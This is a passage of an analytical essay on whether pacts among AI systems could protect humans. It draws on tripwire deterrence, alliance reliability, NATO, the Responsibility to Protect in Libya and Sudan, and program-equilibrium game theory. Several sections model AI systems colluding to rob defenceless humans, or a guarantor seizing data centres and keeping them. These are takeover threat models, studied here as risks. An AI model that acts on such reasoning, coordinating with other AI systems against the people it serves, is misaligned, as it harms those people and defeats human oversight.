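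Survey experiments test more directly how the public might respond. According to Reiter and Poast, Michael Tomz told some Americans that a president had threatened to drive out an invader and then done nothing. Respondents disapproved more if they also read that 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. In *The tripwire effect*, Musgrave and Ward (2023) studied reactions to attacks on American troops stationed abroad, using invented crises with randomly varied details in one kind of experiment and short stories in another. The attacks' effect on support for intervention was "at best, far weaker" than many analysts assume. A story about dead soldiers cannot reproduce the anger that real deaths would cause, but Schelling's argument depends on a very strong effect, which Musgrave and Ward did not find.

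Some scholars still defend small forces. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, predicts that nationalism will compel a government to honour its promise once its troops are in danger. Some publics may react that way, but an AI guarantor might have nothing like nationalism.

In the six-system illustration, suppose success is worth 1.4 to a guarantor that would have to give up 2 to be the decisive third participant. It has placed equipment worth 1 beside the people it promised to protect. If the attacker destroys the equipment at once, the guarantor loses it whether or not it responds, so it still does better by standing aside. If responding would save the equipment, the guarantor gains 2.4 by giving up 2, so it will act. An AI system without anger or pride would therefore need to have something near the humans that it could still rescue.

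Reiter and Poast recommend forces large enough to slow an attacker. In 2021 NATO had a battalion of roughly 1,000 soldiers in each of the three Baltic states. In a 2016 war game by the research organisation RAND, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO agreed to plan for larger forces, and Germany began building up a brigade of about 5,000 in Lithuania.

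### How often allies keep their promises in war

Early statistical studies suggested that allies join a state at war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many treaties do not require an ally to fight in every war. Some apply only to a particular enemy or region, and others require only neutrality. When the researchers compared what each ally did with what its treaty required, they found that allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time.

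Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found only 50%. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research institute, gives more detail about defence pacts. Her figures imply that allies kept 36 of 59 such promises before 1945 and only six of 43 afterwards. The most recent estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, is again more favourable:

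| Study | Period | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Several kinds, including non-aggression | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Several kinds | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts only | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances that a war brought into effect | About two-thirds |

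Part of the gap comes from the kinds of promise, since a state can keep a non-aggression pact by doing nothing but may have to fight to keep a defence pact. The counting method also matters, because Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's can record several broken promises when one attack obliges several allies to help and none does. Chiba and colleagues also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but attribute this to a few closely related cases.

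Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also count a defence promise as kept only if the ally joined the war, which usually meant contributing at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100. By this test, the United States broke its promise to Taiwan in 1958, when China bombarded islands that Taiwan held near the Chinese coast. That verdict seems too harsh. American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys, and Taiwan kept the islands. As Storm points out, the treaty required each party only to "act to meet the common danger" according to its constitutional processes.

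A deeper problem is that attackers choose their targets. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are reliable and 20 are not. Attackers can usually tell the difference, so they attack two states with reliable allies and ten with unreliable ones. Allies then keep their promises in only two of the twelve wars (17%), even though 80% of the alliances are reliable. Storm found that war tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. NATO is not in the sample because al-Qaeda was not a state.

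But studying only wars can hide broken promises. Johnson and Wolford argue in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* (2022) that signs of an unreliable ally provoke disputes but encourage the threatened state to make concessions before a war begins. Czechoslovakia made such concessions in 1938, and a study of wars would miss France's broken promise because no war followed.

The data are therefore useful as a warning about where an attack would come, but not for estimating the odds that NATO would keep its promise. An AI system planning to rob humans would look for the people whom the fewest guarantors cared about, and a pact that was reliable on average might still fail to protect them.

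### American promises in 2025 and 2026

On his way to NATO's summit at The Hague in June 2025, President Donald Trump said there were "numerous definitions" of Article 5. The next day he said the United States was with its allies all the way. At the summit, the allies agreed to raise spending on defence and security to 5% of their national income by 2035, including 3.5% for core military needs. According to *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026), an Associated Press report on WTOP News, the allies had largely given him what he wanted.

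In September 2025 Russia tested the alliance without clearly attacking it. About twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4, which any member can do when it feels threatened. NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern border, but no member invoked Article 5. Since each ally can decide what help is necessary, allies may do little in response to a small attack.

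In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European NATO allies unless Denmark sold Greenland to the United States, then dropped the threat within days. Article 5 offers little reassurance to a small ally that fears the member it most relies on for protection.

By the summer, both sides were emphasising money and unity. In June, NATO secretary general Mark Rutte said that "Europe is stepping up" (NATO, *Secretary General meets President Trump in Washington*, 2026). In July, the Jerusalem Post's *Ankara NATO summit to back Article 5, approve major Ukraine aid package* reported that the allies would again call their commitment "ironclad".

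According to *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026), from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, the Polish president's office said that Trump had affirmed NATO's mutual-defence commitment by telephone on 29 November 2026. Three days later a reporter asked him directly whether he would defend NATO under Article 5. "They know what has to happen," he replied, and turned to how much more the allies were spending. The same day his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called NATO stronger than ever but warned that the war in Ukraine could spread to allied territory. Allied ministers were discussing a Polish request to consider shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine, but Germany was sceptical.

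Rutte has defended some ambiguity about how NATO would apply Article 5, while insisting that Russia knows where the red lines are. This ambiguity is useful because an attacker that knew exactly what would bring a response could stop just short of it. But it is more dangerous for an attacker to doubt whether the strongest ally would respond at all. The Turkish-linked outlet Clash Report, which ERR cites, says that Trump's vagueness may keep allied spending rising but also gives Russia a reason to test him. The higher spending is evidence for his approach, and it also makes Europe less dependent on whether he would respond.

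Nieman and Gibler note that the members most exposed to Russia are also the most doubtful that NATO will defend them. Their research suggests that strategic circumstances explain better than democracy or shared values whether states honour their alliances. If that is right, Trump's words matter less than whether the United States still has strong enough interests in Europe to defend it.

### What allies get in return

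Allies have a good reason to honour Article 5 because each may later need the others' help. Denmark's soldiers in Afghanistan were helping the country that Denmark would need most if Russia attacked it. But the Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* calls American alliances like this one "asymmetric in practice", because most allies could do little to defend the United States.

But a weak ally can offer things other than military strength. Iceland, a founding member, has no army, but it let the United States use an air base from which American aircraft tracked Soviet submarines in the North Atlantic. Larger allies provide bases and trade, and their independence keeps a rival from controlling Europe. Because allies have something to give, a guarantor that decides it is getting too little can ask for better terms, as Trump did when he demanded that allies spend more.

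Humans who no longer owned the data centres and power stations would have even less to offer AI guarantors than Iceland had to offer the United States. Software might carry out a promise without the guarantor's further consent, but the guarantor would still need a reason to make it.

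## Libya and Syria: the Responsibility to Protect

In September 2005 the world's governments made a commitment called the Responsibility to Protect (R2P), which covers anyone whose own government is committing mass atrocities against them or failing to prevent such atrocities. It is the closest precedent for a pact that protects humans. The people it covers had even less to offer than NATO's smallest allies. Unlike Belgium in 1839, they signed nothing, and most of them cannot defend themselves.

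### From Rwanda to the 2005 summit

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers there when the killing began. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew the rest of its troops, and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, which the Council had declared a safe area.

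NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, without the Security Council's permission, to stop Yugoslav attacks on Kosovo Albanians. Russia and China would have vetoed the campaign, and many governments considered it illegal. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked in 2000 how the world should "respond to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica" if intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty.

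A commission set up by the Canadian government offered an answer in December 2001. It argued that a state has a duty to protect its own people, and that other states inherit this duty if it cannot or will not do so. The commission set six tests for using force:

- Just cause: large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing is under way or imminent.
- Right intention: the main purpose is to stop the suffering.
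- Last resort: there are good grounds for thinking that milder measures would fail.
- Proportional means: the force is no greater than protection requires.
- Reasonable prospects: the action is likely to work and unlikely to make matters worse.
- Right authority: the Security Council should approve, though the General Assembly or a regional organisation might act if it fails to.

The commission said that overthrowing a government was not in itself a legitimate aim, though protecting people might require destroying the government's ability to harm them. It also asked the Council's permanent members not to use their vetoes in such cases unless their vital interests were at stake.

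Governments kept the principle in 2005 but left out the tests and the request about vetoes. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005) reproduces the two main paragraphs. In paragraph 138, each state accepts responsibility for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, governments say they are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", if peaceful means are inadequate and a state is manifestly failing to protect its people.

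In paragraph 139, governments said they were prepared to act but did not oblige themselves to. John Bolton, the American ambassador to the UN, had insisted during the negotiations that they would have no legal obligation to intervene. In this respect the promise was weaker than the League's, which obliged members to impose sanctions once they accepted that a state had broken the Covenant. Under paragraph 139, Council members can agree that genocide is taking place and still do nothing without breaking any rule.

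### Libya: two resolutions in three weeks

Protests against Muammar Qaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, began in the eastern city of Benghazi in mid-February 2011, and armed rebels soon controlled the city. On 26 February the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze the leaders' assets and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. But by mid-March government troops had retaken several towns and were approaching Benghazi, which had about 700,000 inhabitants. Qaddafi said on 17 March that he would show no mercy to those who resisted, but that rebels who laid down their weapons would be safe.

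The Council met that evening for 55 minutes and adopted Resolution 1973, which banned flights over Libya and let states use all necessary measures to protect civilians, but ruled out any foreign occupation force (United Nations, *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’*, 2011). Ten members voted for it and none against, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said there were "perhaps only a matter of hours" left. Russia's representative complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what the limits would be. Brazil's representative feared that force might do more harm than good to the civilians it was meant to protect.

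China said it let the resolution pass because it took the requests of the Arab League and the African Union seriously. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone five days before the vote, and Qaddafi had few friends left among Arab governments. Libya was also close to Europe, across the Mediterranean, and had weak air defences, so the danger to the guarantors was small. Enemy fire killed no NATO airmen during the campaign.

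Even so, the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained in June that every NATO member had voted for the mission but fewer than half had taken part, and fewer than a third had joined in the bombing.

### From protecting civilians to removing Qaddafi

On 19 March French aircraft attacked government vehicles outside Benghazi, and American and British missiles hit Libya's air defences. The immediate danger to the city passed within days. NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March and kept bombing for seven months.

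In mid-April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. A few days earlier he had accepted an African Union ceasefire plan, which the rebels rejected because it did not require him to leave. France later dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains. The rebels took Tripoli in August, and on 20 October, after NATO aircraft struck Qaddafi's convoy, they captured and killed him near his home town of Sirte.

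NATO governments could argue that protecting civilians required Qaddafi's defeat. He had announced ceasefires and kept fighting, his troops were shelling the city of Misurata, and they could have returned to Benghazi once the aircraft left. This is a reasonable argument for destroying artillery near a besieged city, but a poor one for attacking troops that were retreating or threatened no civilians. The political scientist Alan Kuperman says in the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* that NATO attacked such troops.

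The resolution had no end date. Governments that thought NATO had gone too far needed a new resolution to stop it, and the United States, Britain and France could each veto one. The Council ended the authorisation only after Qaddafi was dead.

Libyans held a largely peaceful election in July 2012, but the militias would not disarm. Kuperman's brief also describes scores of revenge killings and the expulsion of 30,000 mostly black residents from the town of Tawergha. Rival governments fought a second civil war from 2014, and Libya remained divided more than a decade later. The countries that had bombed Qaddafi's army sent no comparable force to keep order afterwards. Resolution 1973 barred an occupation, and none of them wanted to pay for one.

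### Did the intervention save lives?

*A Model Intervention?*, a chapter in a book on NATO, recounts that the alliance's top American representatives called the Libya campaign a "model intervention". Kuperman (2013), in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?*, replied that it was "a model of failure". He argued that Qaddafi was about to win a six-week war, and that NATO's help let the rebels prolong it for seven more months.

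| Estimate | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before NATO acted | About 1,000 | Kuperman's estimate for soldiers, rebels and civilians |
| Further deaths in 2011 | At least 7,000 | Kuperman's estimate, which assumes the war would otherwise have ended in March |
| Deaths on the rebel side | 4,700, with 2,100 people missing from both sides | A count by the postwar Libyan government |
| Possible deaths in Benghazi | Up to 100,000 | A warning attributed to the White House adviser Dennis Ross, with no published calculation |

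By Kuperman's figures, the intervention saved lives in 2011 only if Qaddafi's victory would have killed more than 7,000 people, or about 1% of Benghazi's population. He thinks there was virtually no risk of a bloodbath, because government troops had not committed one in the towns they had already retaken. In Misurata, a city of 400,000, the first seven weeks of fighting killed 257 people. At the same rate, about 450 people would have died in Benghazi. Only 30 of Misurata's 949 wounded were women or children, which Kuperman takes as evidence that the army was aiming at fighters.

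The Misurata figures are weaker evidence than Kuperman suggests for his claim that Qaddafi's forces did not target civilians. Many of the wounded men may have been civilians, and women and children may have stayed indoors. NATO countries were also bombing Qaddafi's forces for about three of the seven weeks. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2012 that those forces had committed crimes against humanity, which is hard to reconcile with Kuperman's claim.

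Deaths in battle may also be a poor guide to what a government will do after it wins. Qaddafi's guards killed about 1,200 inmates at Tripoli's Abu Salim prison in 1996. When the Syrian army crushed a revolt in Hama in 1982, it probably killed at least 10,000 people in a city about a third the size of Benghazi.

British politicians had much the same dispute. George Joffé, a specialist on North Africa, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that fears of a massacre were "vastly overstated" (*Oral evidence*, 2015), and the committee reached a similar conclusion in its *Libya* (2016) report. A commentator in The National found this conclusion astounding and thought the committee had underestimated Qaddafi. The government also rejected the committee's criticism, according to Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention*.

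Others defend the intervention by saying that Libya would otherwise have become another Syria. A Cato Institute commentary replies that if the rebels had held on without help, people would probably have kept dying at about the 2011 rate, roughly a fifth of Syria's annual toll.

A massacre of tens of thousands in Benghazi was unlikely, but several thousand people could quite possibly have been killed during and after the city's capture. Kuperman is therefore probably right that the whole campaign led to more deaths than it prevented, though he is too confident about it. The first few days of bombing are much easier to defend than the seven months that followed, because they stopped the advance on Benghazi with few deaths. But if NATO had stopped there, it might have had to guard the city for years.

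### Rebels who hope for rescue

Kuperman's other main criticism concerns moral hazard, the tendency of protection to encourage the risks it covers. Rebels may provoke their government into violence if they expect this to bring foreign help. Civilians can then die before any help arrives.

Suppose a revolt has a 5% chance of success without foreign help and a 60% chance with it. The rebels value success at 10 and expect to lose 2 by fighting. If they have no hope of help, their expected gain is only 0.5, less than the expected loss, so they stay peaceful. Fighting becomes worthwhile once they put the chance of help above about 27%. If the true chance is 30%, seven out of ten such revolts will leave civilians to face the army alone. The promise of 2005 creates this danger because governments decide case by case whether to keep it. If they always kept it, it would still encourage revolts, but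 the people it encouraged would at least get help. Nobody would be encouraged by a promise that governments never kept.

The evidence that this happened in Syria is weak. Kuperman says the intervention in Libya encouraged Syria's peaceful protesters to turn to violence in mid-2011, and that the killing rate then rose tenfold. But Syrian troops had been shooting protesters since March, which gave people reason enough to take up arms. Soldiers were also deserting with their weapons. Hope of foreign help may have influenced some rebels, but the timing alone cannot show how many.

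Humans under an AI pact could face the same temptation. A group might sabotage a data centre and then present its owner's response as an attack on humanity, hoping that rival AI systems would destroy the owner. Kuperman recommends that outsiders not reward rebels unless the state is already targeting noncombatants. Guarantors of an AI pact could protect bystanders from the owner's response without rewarding the saboteurs.

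### Syria: eighteen vetoes

On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the Syrian government's repression and raised the possibility of later sanctions. By July 2023 Russia had vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria, and China had joined it on ten. The vetoed drafts included a 2014 referral to the International Criminal Court and several on ceasefires, chemical weapons and aid.

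Russia's representative said in October 2011 that the Council could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya. The argument was more than an excuse, because other governments had similar doubts. South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973 and had little at stake in Syria, yet it abstained in the October vote, as did Brazil, India and Lebanon.

But Libya does not explain why the vetoes continued. In February 2012 a new draft supported an Arab League plan for President Bashar al-Assad to hand over power, and it included a clause stating that it did not authorise force. South Africa, India and eleven other members voted for it, but Russia and China again used their vetoes. Russia sold Assad weapons and had a naval base on his coast. In 2015 it sent aircraft to bomb his opponents, so a permanent member of the Council was fighting for a government that was killing its own people.

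Intervention in Syria faced obstacles besides the veto. In August 2013 a nerve-gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, a year after President Barack Obama had said that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. The House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against British military action, and Obama asked Congress for approval but never got a vote. He then accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The United States began bombing Syria in 2014, but mainly to fight Islamic State, a jihadist group that had also killed Americans.

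The UN human rights office estimated that the Syrian civil war killed more than 306,000 civilians in its first ten years. Assad fell in December 2024, when rebels took Damascus.

### Myanmar and Sudan

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators said its top generals should face prosecution for genocide. The army seized power in February 2021. Some protesters carried signs asking for R2P, and the army later shot at them. The Council did not pass its first resolution on the crisis until December 2022. The resolution demanded an end to the violence but imposed no arms embargo, and China, India and Russia abstained.

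Inter Press Service blames veto deadlock for the failures in Syria and Myanmar. The expectation of a Chinese or Russian veto kept stronger measures against Myanmar from reaching a vote. The Gambia, a small West African state with no veto, took the most determined legal action, suing Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice in 2019. The court heard the main arguments in January 2026.

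The Council had plenty of warning in Sudan. War broke out in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias behind the Darfur atrocities of the 2000s. In June 2024 the Council demanded that the RSF end its siege of El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur that the RSF did not control. At a meeting that September, UN official Martha Pobee said efforts to prevent an escalation had failed and asked members to use their "collective leverage", according to the United Nations' *Amid ‘Atrocious’ Humanitarian Situation in North Darfur*.

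The RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025, after a siege of more than 500 days, and reportedly killed nearly 500 people at its maternity hospital. The United Nations' *El Fasher in ‘Even Darker Hell’, UN Officials Tell Security Council* reports that Pobee told the Council it had "not taken decisive action" despite months of warnings. Council members responded with a press statement, *Sudan*, which again urged the RSF to obey the 2024 resolution.

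In February 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found "indicators of a genocidal path" in the RSF's actions at El Fasher. Britain and the United States had by then sanctioned some RSF commanders, according to the United Nations' *Entering Fourth Year, Sudan’s Brutal Civil War Hits ‘Horrific Milestone’*. allAfrica's *Sudan* says that by June the Council was expressing concern about another city, El Obeid, where RSF drones had reportedly killed more than 1,000 civilians since January.

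El Obeid is outside Darfur, the only region the Council's 2004 arms embargo covers. The United States proposed extending the embargo to all of Sudan, but members could not agree. In October 2026 they unanimously renewed the existing sanctions unchanged for two months, according to UA.News' *UN Security Council extends Sudan sanctions until 11 December*.

In November 2024, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on protecting Sudanese civilians, but other governments have held back too. Sudan's government names the United Arab Emirates as the RSF's main sponsor, and UN experts have called reports of Emirati arms deliveries credible. The Emirates deny this. They are also a rich and useful partner for several Western governments, as Italy was for France in 1935.

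### Twenty years on

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly*, António Guterres marked the anniversary of the Responsibility to Protect in 2025 by calling it "an unfulfilled promise", though a UN survey had found strong support for it among member states. A year later, in *Amid Rise in Conflicts, Impunity for International Law Violations, Responsibility to Protect*, he still described responses as often "too little, too late".

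The UN Secretary-General's anniversary report describes rising atrocities, double standards and a Security Council paralysed by vetoes, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General’s 2025 Report on R2P* (2025). The number of forcibly displaced people rose from 37 million in 2005 to 123 million in 2024. This increase is a poor measure of the doctrine, since many people fled ordinary wars and nobody knows how many would have fled if the doctrine had not existed.

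The report also lists some successes. More than a dozen states have created their own bodies to prevent atrocities, and in 2017 West African governments helped end a crisis in the Gambia after President Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to leave office. Troops led by Senegal crossed the border, and he went into exile within days. But Senegal had good reasons to act whether or not the doctrine existed. It surrounds the Gambia on land, had far stronger forces, and would have had to take in most of the refugees from a war there.

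By 2022, Inter Press Service reports, 121 states had signed a code promising not to vote against credible draft Security Council resolutions meant to stop mass atrocities. Of the five permanent members, only Britain and France had signed. The code has little effect on the Council's deadlock while the United States, Russia and China stay out.

### Making the duty harder to ignore

The people of El Fasher could not vote in the Security Council or threaten to withhold their help in the next crisis. If NATO's members abandoned Estonia, however, its neighbours would start to doubt their own protection. Humans who relied on AI guarantors could be in a position like El Fasher's, because the guarantors could ignore an attack on them without making one another feel less safe. If the pact also protected AI systems, the threat of expulsion might deter a guarantor from ignoring such an attack, but the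 other members might need the offender too much to expel it.

A pact could also limit its members' freedom to choose by changing what happens when they disagree. In the Security Council, one permanent member can block action. A pact could instead start sanctions automatically once independent monitors reported an attack on humans, and continue them unless most members voted to stop. Under a similar rule in the Council, Russia would have needed seven other votes to block sanctions on Syria. Such a rule would work better for sanctions than for force. In 2013 the United States was ready to bomb Assad's army without the Council's approval, so a veto was not what stopped it, and a different voting rule would not have made it more willing.

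A stronger duty to act would make it more important to limit what guarantors may do. An AI system authorised to stop an attacker might seize the attacker's data centres and refuse to return them, saying that humans would otherwise be in danger. This would sometimes be true, and humans might be unable to tell when. In November 2011 Brazil proposed that the Council monitor how states used such mandates. A pact could go further by making each authorisation expire after a few weeks unless members renewed it, so that a guarantor could not prolong its own mission with a veto.

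It could also require guarantors to give up whatever they captured. But the chance to keep a rival's data centres might be an AI system's main reason for defending humans. Removing that reward would make the guarantors less dangerous to humans but also less likely to defend them.

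## Programs that can read each other: could enforcement be automatic?

Even a government that intends to defend its allies cannot prove that it will, because a later cabinet or parliament can refuse to fight. This is one reason NATO members rely on joint commands and stationed troops as well as on Article 5. An AI system runs on code and stored numbers, which another system might be able to read before deciding whether to trust it. If the code makes the system help stop attacks on humans, and nobody can change it afterwards, the other members need not worry that it will refuse when an attack comes.

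Game theorists have studied players that can read one another since the 1980s, usually in a much simpler setting than a war.

### Trusting an exact copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets the payoffs at 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0, although both would prefer to get 2.

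In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes his program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If one player submits this program, the other gets 2 by submitting the same one and at most 0 by submitting anything else, because the first program will then defect. Neither player gains by switching programs, even if they never meet again, so the two copies form a stable outcome called a program equilibrium.

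However, an extra blank line in one copy would make both programs defect, although they would otherwise behave identically. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) warn that a population of such programs would resemble an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". AI systems from different companies would almost never be exact copies, so they would fail the test even if all of them wanted to protect humans.

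### Looking for a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot can prove only true statements. But when two FairBots meet, each must prove that the other will cooperate, which depends on what the other can prove about it, so it is not obvious that either will find a proof.

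A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Suppose a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove the statement itself. Call the two FairBots A and B. A cooperates if there is a proof that B will, and B cooperates if there is a proof that A will. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates. The two programs can even be in different programming languages.

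That argument puts no limit on how long the programs can search. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for programs with limited memory and speed.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a suspicious program, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and a lenient one, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Surprisingly, if both programs in a pair can search for long enough, two suspicious programs cooperate and two lenient ones defect. The lenient pair defects because Löb's theorem provides a proof that both will.

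Duclaux and colleagues settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open by showing that when a suspicious program meets a lenient one, the suspicious program defects and the lenient one cooperates, so the lenient program loses 1. They checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. But the outcomes of two pairings among the eight simple programs in their main experiment depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. Members of a pact would therefore need to work out what their programs would do together, because designing each program with good intentions does not guarantee a good result.

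Barasz and colleagues also criticise FairBot for cooperating with programs that cooperate with everyone, since it could score 3 instead of 2 by defecting against them. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It therefore cooperates only with programs that can withhold cooperation. Humans who could not read the programs and had nothing left to withhold would be in the same position as the program that cooperates with everyone.

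### Running the other program

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do. Oesterheld's alternative to proof is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does.

If both players submit this program, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each step has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after twenty steps on average. The last program cooperates without simulating anything, and each earlier one copies the choice of the program it simulated, so both players cooperate. A player that always defects gets 0.15 on average against this program, compared with the 2 it could have had by cooperating. According to *A Note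 on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), programs that simulate and programs that look for proofs can also cooperate with each other, so members would not all have to use the same method.

Oesterheld's program has two problems when there are three or more players. Each program has to simulate several others, which simulate several more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. It may also be unclear whom to punish, because a program that defects in a simulation may only be punishing another for defecting earlier. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which limits the layers of simulation and lets each program reconstruct who defected first.

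### What the folk theorems prove

In game theory, a "folk theorem" is a result about how wide a range of outcomes can be stable. Tennenholtz proved one for any number of players whose programs can read each other. For any average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, some set of programs can make those payoffs stable, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others did their worst to it.

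*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* give similar results for players with private information, such as how strong they are. In the second, players can also make their disclosures conditional, and if one breaks the arrangement, the others punish it without revealing their secrets to it. This would be useful to AI systems, because code that proves a promise may also show rivals where to attack. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that having to reveal strategies or source code may make conditional commitments impractical.

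The theorems show which outcomes could be stable, but not which will happen. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players make definite choices in a stable outcome of the original game, that outcome remains stable when programs can read each other. So in the six-system illustration, the systems could all read one another perfectly and still let an attack on humans succeed.

The minimum payoff in the theorems also depends on what a player can do for itself. Even if humans count as players, those who could not resist the AI systems could end up with almost nothing in an outcome that meets the theorems' conditions. A party that submits no program is not a player, and the theorems guarantee it nothing.

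### A binding lottery

In the version of the illustration where stopping the attacker is worth only 1.4 to each of the five guarantors, nobody acts, because acting costs 2. The five can change this by agreeing to a binding lottery, in which a random draw chooses three of the five to stop the sixth system if it attacks humans. Each then has a three in five chance of having to act, so its average cost is 1.2 and its average net gain is 0.2, the same as if the five shared the cost equally.

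The number that sign is crucial:

| Systems that sign | Average cost to each | Average gain if success is worth 1.4 | Average gain if success is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.6 | 1 |

At 1.4, four systems would lose by going ahead without the fifth, so the pact should take effect only if all five sign. A system that refuses then prevents the pact and gets nothing, while one that signs can expect 0.2. Without this rule, each system would prefer to stay out and get 1.4 for free.

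However, signing is not enough, because each of the three chosen systems would still do better by backing out after the draw, even though the effort would then fail. The lottery works only if the systems have already lost the ability to refuse. If the attacker can see that they cannot refuse, it will probably not attack, and none of them will have to contribute.

The five also need to choose the enforcers by a random draw that they can all see. If each decided independently at random whether to act, too many or too few would often act, and no set of odds would make all five better off than if nobody acted. They could hold a fair draw by exchanging encrypted numbers, unlocking them all at once and using the total to choose the enforcers. If they held the draw only after the attack, the attacker could not know in advance which three to disable.

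It may be unclear beforehand which of the six systems will attack. If the pact needed all six signatures, a system planning an attack could block it by refusing to sign. The systems could instead make six agreements, each among five systems and directed against the sixth, much as Gladstone made separate treaties about Belgium with France and Prussia in 1870. A system that refused to help against others could then block the five agreements that needed its signature, but not the one directed against itself.

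When programs enforce the arrangement by reading one another, one system that drops out releases all the others from their obligation to protect humans, as under a collective guarantee. The systems therefore keep one another in line by threatening to let humans suffer.

Self-binding can also help free-riders. If success is worth 3, four of the five systems, or even three, still gain by running the lottery without the rest. A system that visibly makes itself unable to help can therefore leave the work to the others and get the full 3. Two systems can do this safely, but if three do it at once, the remaining two cannot stop the attack. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) similarly notes that conditional commitments can support threats as well as promises.

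### A pact to rob humans

Suppose now that humans own things worth 12 to the AI systems and cannot defend them. The six systems could agree to take everything and divide it equally, getting 2 each.

If each system values human safety at 1.4, it gains 0.6 by joining the robbery. That is better for it than the protective pact, even if the pact would deter every attack without a fight. At that value, the systems gain from robbery only if the human holdings are worth more than 8.4. If each values human safety at 3, robbery leaves it worse off by 1. So binding makes it easier for the systems to carry out whichever agreement they prefer, but it doesn't make them kind or hostile.

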